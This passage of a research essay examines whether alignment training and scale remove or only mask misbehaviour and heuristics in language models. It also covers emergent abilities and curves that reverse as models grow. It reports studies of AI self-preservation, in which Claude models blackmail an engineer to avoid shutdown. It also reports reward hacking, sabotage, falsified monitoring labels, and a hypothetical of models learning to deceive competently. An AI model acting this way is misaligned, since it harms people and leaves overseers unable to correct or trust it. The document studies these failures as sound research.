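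The third remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model in the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable in this case, so that it has less reason to behave badly elsewhere. This too left misalignment in contexts that resembled the training data. Using training examples that the model had written itself, or that included reasoning, reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

The surviving misbehavior does not count as narrowing, because it is as unwanted in the remaining contexts as it was in the others. It could be masked, with good training outweighing a general tendency to misbehave except where a cue strengthens it. The model could also have learned two separate characters and a rule for choosing between them, in which case nothing would push it toward misbehavior on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues lean toward the second description, but they measured only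 the models' answers. Logits could help distinguish the two, as they did for the car wash. If the tendency is masked, misaligned answers to ordinary questions should still be more probable than they were before the bad training, even though the model almost never gives them.

Dubiński and colleagues compare their findings to a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Safety training on chats made the model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted on its own. This setup is closer to ordinary development than poisonous recipes are, since developers train models on scored coding tasks and use chats to make them safe.

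### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic's commercial models had a similar gap. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in situations this training did not cover, the models reverted to expectations about AI behavior learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction. In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a different name than when it was called Claude. The correction was therefore partly tied to the name, though the model also misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

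Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to close the gap. The obvious one was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to thousands of dilemmas like those in the test. In a second version, the responses also discussed the AI's ethics and values. A third set consisted of chats in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

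| Added training data | Amount | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas with good behavior and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored practically the same on the test but behaved differently elsewhere. In an automated audit of a broader range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because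 it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Neither the documents nor the stories were designed around the test scenarios, but training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises improved results further, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

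### What separates the corrections that carried over

Kutasov and colleagues think reasons matter more than actions. The fall from 15% to 3% supports this view, because the dilemmas were of the same kind and the main difference was how the AI explained itself. But the larger set of dilemmas also contained reasons, and the advice chats still carried over better to the audit. Reasons alone therefore cannot explain the difference, unless the audit happened to resemble the advice chats more closely.

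Training on advice was also not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise each piece of advice to match the relevant part of the constitution. When they skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The content of the answers evidently mattered a great deal, but it is hard to say which part of it. The revised answers may have contained better arguments, or may just have been more consistent with one another.

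Variety in the training data is another plausible factor. A model trained on thousands of dilemmas with the same structure could learn a simple rule, such as refusing whenever a prompt presents a powerless AI with an obvious temptation. It would then pass the test without any general concern about harm, much as a model that always recommends driving passes the car wash question. The correction would itself be a heuristic. Training on advice about many subjects, from copyright disputes to workplace oversight, offers no such easy cue. This explanation would fit the tendency of networks to learn simple rules in other tasks, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test it directly, and they say they lack a full explanation of why their methods work.

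OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither kind of document. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, without any safety training.

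On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In chats, the models with either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the model without documents, and on one benchmark the misaligned documents helped more. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment might make the subject more prominent for the model, regardless of what the AI in them chooses.

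OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear benefit from 14 million tokens of stories, so the amount of text does not explain why Anthropic's documents worked better. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, which again suggests that giving reasons is not enough. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's documents described a particular character, Claude, and later training taught the model to act as that character. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model may never have connected the AIs in them with its own behavior. But the models and tests also differed, and either could be responsible.

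Successes like the advice data also seem atypical. Writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from a team at the company that developed the more successful methods.

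### Whether larger models generalize corrections better

Most of the evidence on size concerns whether corrections last, which is a different matter from whether they spread to new contexts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that a model tends to return to its pretrained behavior because pretraining uses far more data than alignment training does. The argument treats a model as a way to compress text and measures how well it fits a set of data by

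entropy of the data / cross-entropy of the data under the model

The entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to encode the data, and the cross-entropy is the average number needed when the encoding uses the model's predictions. The two are equal for a perfect model, which would score 1. According to the theory, further training changes a model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one, so the model loses its alignment before it loses what it learned in pretraining.

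In the experiments, this tendency grew stronger with more parameters and more pretraining data, though the paper leaves a precise analysis of the effect of parameters to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how larger models lose their alignment faster at first and then more slowly when later training rewards the opposite behavior. Larger models often learn more from each example, so the fast initial loss may come from learning the opposite behavior faster rather than from any special pull toward pretraining.

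Some evidence suggests that corrections that work in small models also work in larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The methods therefore work at more than one model size, but this doesn't show that larger models generalize them better. Anthropic adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

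More capable models may also generalize more widely from bad training. Owain Evans, who worked on *Conditional misalignment*, argues in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment. His leading explanation is that fine-tuning can change which character a model plays. If stronger models infer a whole character from fewer examples, they should also generalize more from good examples, which could help explain why so little advice had such a large effect on Claude. But this is speculative, and a stronger model is not necessarily a larger one. GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than GPT-4o in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, but OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count.

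Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements in every production model they applied their methods to, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledge having no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. The production models also differed in much besides size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give the same correction to models that differ only in parameter count, then compare how much each improves both close to the training data and far from it.

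Scale has not solved the problem so far. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Case studies cannot show how common such behavior is or whether it is becoming rarer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which may make such behavior harder to notice. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

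## Predicting failures: emergent abilities and scaling curves that reverse

Developers test small models partly to predict how larger ones will behave. A model's overall error in predicting text usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so developers can extend the curve. But scores on some tasks stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, and scores on others fall before they rise, as PaLM's did on several tasks. Extending such a curve from small models gives the wrong forecast for a large one.

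### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters, and then scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ operations.

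A flat curve can also mislead people about what scale will achieve. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

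Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

p^L

The table shows what this means for an answer of ten tokens.

| Each token right | Wrong tokens on average | Whole answer right |
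|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A modest improvement in per-token accuracy, from 80% to 95%, raises the score from 11% to 60%. Errors are not independent, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Their progress looked smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With enough test problems, even the smallest models got more whole answers right than expected by chance.

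Wei, Tay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple choice has a threshold too. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26% while a wrong option stays at 25%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. When they scored LaMDA's probabilities instead, its jumps on such tests disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use other measures.

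But better measures have not made task scores predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only once a model's prediction error fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, though this evidence comes from training a single model, not from comparing models of different sizes.

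*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It also cites evidence that prediction error is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that nobody can refute the claim that scale produces new abilities until its supporters predict which abilities will appear and when. The same applies to a claim that a larger model will eventually overcome a heuristic.

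### Luck in training

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in size and in random factors such as their starting state. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

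As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump if one network happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed. The successful and unsuccessful networks remained distinct groups on a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the split.

Another of their experiments used the task that Mueller and colleagues gave to language models, turning statements into questions. The training examples again fitted both the correct rule and the heuristic of moving the first auxiliary verb, and the test used sentences for which the two give different answers. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent, but they didn't always learn the correct rule. Most scored 100%, while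 some scored 0%, which means they applied the heuristic every time. Networks were more likely to learn the correct rule when more training sentences had a structure that favors it, but some still learned the heuristic when all the additional sentences had that structure.

Luck can even produce a U-shaped curve. As Zhao and colleagues widened the networks in a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose, but accuracy among the successful networks rose throughout. Suppose the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 60%, 30% and 80%, successful networks score 80%, 85% and 95%, and the rest score zero. The averages are then 48%, 26% and 76%. So a dip at the middle size doesn't necessarily mean that every model of that size has a heuristic that smaller ones lack.

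It is less clear how much luck matters in large language models. Training many of these from scratch was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models and trained them further. With 0.5 billion parameters, the 80 copies split into two groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. With 1.5 billion, all of them did about as well as guessing or better, so in this case size made the outcome more reliable.

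### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A flat average can also conceal opposite changes on different questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice tasks and gave each answer a score of

−(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the right option as a share of the probability given to all the options. A perfect answer scores 0 and a confidently wrong one scores −1. Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by how well models did on them below the emergence threshold, the amount of training compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply.

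On the hardest questions, performance followed a U-shaped curve as training compute increased. On the easiest ones, it rose, fell and then rose again. These hypothetical scores show how the two patterns can cancel out:

| | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Hard questions | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Average | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

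Average performance stays flat until the last model. Wu and Lo found this kind of pattern, with varying clarity, on six tasks with emergent abilities: MMLU, arithmetic, questions in Persian, knowledge of Hindu mythology, combinations of concepts, and analogies. They did not find it on three tasks where performance improves steadily with scale.

They suggest that hard questions contain a distractor task, as in the Inverse Scaling Prize. One of their examples asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", a probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which a model that ignored the "doesn't" should reject. The example is therefore weak evidence that the models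 overlooked the negation.

For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent, in which networks of intermediate size fit the noise in their training data and larger ones perform better again. They did not test either explanation.

Sorting the questions by average score may also have created part of the pattern. A model that can't answer any of the questions and gives each of four options 25% scores −0.56 on every question. Suppose somewhat larger models can't answer them either, but always give option C 70% and each of the others 10%. They score −0.09 when C is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. The questions where C is right would then be classed as easy and the rest as hard, and performance would appear to improve with scale on the easy questions and decline on the hard ones.

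Something like this did happen in individual cases. On two unrelated questions in the hardest group, Pythia-70M gave 48% to option D and 17% to each of the others. D was right for only one of them, so its good score there does not reflect knowledge that larger models lost. The pattern is absent from the three steadily improving tasks, which suggests that sorting is not the whole explanation. A better test would use one set of models to sort the questions and another to draw the curves.

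The shape of the curves also depends on the measure. Accuracy on the hardest questions shows no clear U, because it falls below chance and stays near zero while the models' probabilities are already changing. When Wu and Lo used each option's raw probability, without comparing it with the other options, the decline disappeared on arithmetic and on the Persian questions.

### Forecasting the jump

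Wu and Lo used the two patterns to forecast when performance would take off. Their method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich, has five steps:

1. Keep only the models below the emergence threshold.
2. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
3. Fit one curve to the scores on easy questions and another to the scores on hard ones, and extend both beyond the threshold.
4. Average the two extended curves.
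5. Convert the result into accuracy, using the relationship between score and accuracy in the smaller models.

They compared Slice-and-Sandwich with fitting a single S-shaped curve to accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, the single curve forecast accuracy fairly well but missed the acceleration. On analogies, where accuracy had been declining slightly, the single curve predicted no change, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but somewhat overestimated it. They also tested the method on the questions in Persian. They showed these comparisons in graphs and did not report an average error.

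The results show that small models' answers contain information that average accuracy doesn't capture. They are less convincing as a test of forecasting, because Wu and Lo found each threshold by looking at where accuracy had jumped, which a real forecaster could not do. To address this, they also tried earlier cutoffs, as low as 40% of the threshold compute on MMLU, and most of the forecasts still showed the rise.

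The choice of curves helped too. For hard questions they used a quadratic, which must eventually turn upward when fitted to a decline that is leveling off. They chose both curve shapes knowing that performance later improved, and more flexible curves forecast badly. The method would therefore probably predict a recovery even on a task where larger models keep getting worse.

### Errors that a score leaves out

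Average scores can also hide errors that remain in the most capable models. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues argued in *Nature* that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes a more specific case in which the most capable models make the worst forecasts.

Up to 30 models were asked to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or collapse, such as cases in an epidemic. The models gave five percentiles for each forecast instead of one number. A 90th percentile of 2,000 cases means the model assigns a 10% chance to more than 2,000.

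Suppose two models assign a 30% chance to more than 1,000 cases, and the outcome is 500. A yes-or-no score for that threshold gives both the same penalty, 0.3² = 0.09. But if one model's 90th percentile is 2,000 and the other's is 50,000, the second forecast is much worse. Merrill and colleagues therefore also used a measure that adds up such penalties over every possible threshold.

In a simulated strategy game, the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was 0.67 at short range but −0.42 at the longest range. When Merrill and colleagues used a single threshold to score forecasts of the quantities most prone to decline, the correlation was +0.50. More capable models can therefore look better or worse on the same answers, depending on how the answers are scored.

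Most of the error came from the models' upper estimates. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised their 90th percentiles to match, but their 10th percentiles changed little. The correlation between capability and forecast performance was −0.62 in simulated epidemics but +0.61 in a comparison that had steady growth and a similar crash, so crashes alone do not explain the failure.

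This fits a heuristic of assuming that current growth will continue, which is right in the short run but wrong when something stops the growth. Naming the country and start date reversed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, but similar information had no effect for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, it noted that currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts reached about seven million times the actual outcome.

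Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trend had broken, so these cases cannot show how often models fail this way. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962 and were not selected for severity. The correlation still fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.42 at 16 weeks. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

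These comparisons measure capability by scores on other benchmarks, not by model size. To separate the effects of size and training, Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. More parameters and the additional training each made long-range forecasts of crashes worse, and the two effects compounded.

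Such failures can matter even when they are rare. In Hakim's count, the 115 ordinary benchmark problems on which larger models did worse make up 7.7% of the total, few enough for an average to hide the decline. A forecaster who knows only that the average will rise cannot tell whether performance on those problems will also improve.

### Systematic and random errors

A heuristic should produce systematic errors, because it favors the same wrong answer each time. If the errors of larger models become more random, that might suggest that heuristics matter less. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

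error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the error from inconsistency between attempts. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error. It can rise even while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy MMLU questions became more systematic as the models got larger. Errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. So the few easy questions that large models still get wrong may be a good place to look for heuristics.

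Models also made more random errors when they reasoned for longer. This held when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Both kinds of attempt were about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced models on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But random errors do not show that a heuristic has disappeared. If the heuristic and the correct rule in the hypothetical model A were equally strong, each would determine the answer half the time. The errors would look random even though the heuristic caused them, and they would become systematic if the heuristic grew stronger. Averaging repeated answers reduces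 variance but not bias, so it would not reliably correct such a model.

### Forecasts from the time of the prize

Online discussions of the Inverse Scaling Prize included forecasts that can now be compared with later results. One commenter offered an even bet that scale would solve NeQA, the task with negated questions, within two years. They also offered odds of about 4 to 1 that scale and ordinary fine-tuning together would do so without written reasoning.

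The offer did not define "solve", and the evidence is mixed. On Zhang and colleagues' sample, OpenAI's text-davinci-v3 soon beat chance but did much worse than on the original questions. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that recent commercial models still repeated their original answers to many questions after "not" was added. That study used different questions, so it does not settle the bet, but it shows why a bet on a benchmark is a poor test of whether a heuristic will vanish, since a model can pass the benchmark and make the same mistake elsewhere.

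Another commenter expected GPT-4 or later models to reverse more of the declines. GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect but not on Memo Trap.

The same commenter worried that dangerous behavior could follow a U-shaped curve. A model that has just begun to deceive people might do it so badly that it achieves less than a simpler model that tells the truth. Developers would notice the clumsy attempts, patch them and conclude that the problem was easy to solve, but a larger model might then deceive competently.

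This is an argument by analogy, and none of the prize tasks tested it, but it suggests counting attempts at deception as well as successes. Attempts could rise much earlier, while successes would stay rare until models became good at deceiving. Training against the clumsy attempts would make them harder to count, because a model can stop misbehaving on standard tests and continue in other contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues found for other misbehavior.

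### What removal and masking predict

Removal and masking can produce the same recovery in accuracy but imply different errors in the next model. Each number in the table is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Under masking, the heuristic stays at a strength of 3 while the correct rule grows from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. Under removal, the heuristic weakens from 3 to 1.5 and then 0, while the rule grows only from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

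| Model | Masking, heuristic wrong | Masking, heuristic right | Removal, heuristic wrong | Removal, heuristic right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2 (12%) | +4 | −2 (12%) | +4 |
| Medium | 0 (50%) | +6 | 0 (50%) | +3 |
| Large | +2 (88%) | +8 | +2 (88%) | +2 |
| Next | +4 (98%) | +10 | +2.5 (92%) | +2.5 |

On the questions where the heuristic is wrong, the first three models score the same under masking as under removal. The next model scores higher under masking, but it would also be less dependable. If an unfamiliar context cut the rule to 40% of its strength, the model's accuracy would drop to 45% under masking but only to 73% under removal. Doubling the strength of the misleading cue instead would lower accuracy to 73% under masking and have no effect under removal.

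Such errors may eventually stop even if the heuristic is only masked. If the rule's strength exceeded 7.5, it would outweigh this heuristic even at 40%. To forecast the errors, we therefore need to know the strength of both and how each changes with scale.

Researchers could distinguish masking from removal before accuracy recovers. Between the small and medium models, the logit lead on questions where the heuristic is right grows from 4 to 6 under masking but shrinks from 4 to 3 under removal. Accuracy on these questions stays above 95% in both cases, so researchers would need to examine the logits to see the difference.

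A third kind of question, on which the heuristic favors neither answer, would also identify narrowing. For the rule that longer decimals are larger, 1.4 and 1.5 make a neutral pair, 1.45 and 1.5 make a misleading one, and 1.55 and 1.5 make a helpful one. Models A, B and C would have these leads:

| | Misleading | Neutral | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (masking) | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| B (removal) | +2 | +2 | +2 |
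| C (narrowing) | +2 | +2 | +5 |

This works only if the three kinds of question are otherwise equally difficult and the two influences add up. Real models may violate both conditions, so it would be wise to check the result by ablation. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest training several models of each size, since a trend across single models could be luck. Testing one model on the same questions throughout its training would show whether a heuristic weakens as the model learns, as memorized answers did during grokking.

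The car wash results show why the strengths of both the heuristic and the correction matter. At 10 meters, the preference for walking to a coffee shop was much weaker in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-4B. But needing the car at the car wash lowered that preference by only 3.5 points in the larger model, compared with 13.9 in the smaller one. The correction weakened along with the heuristic, and both models still favored walking to the car wash.
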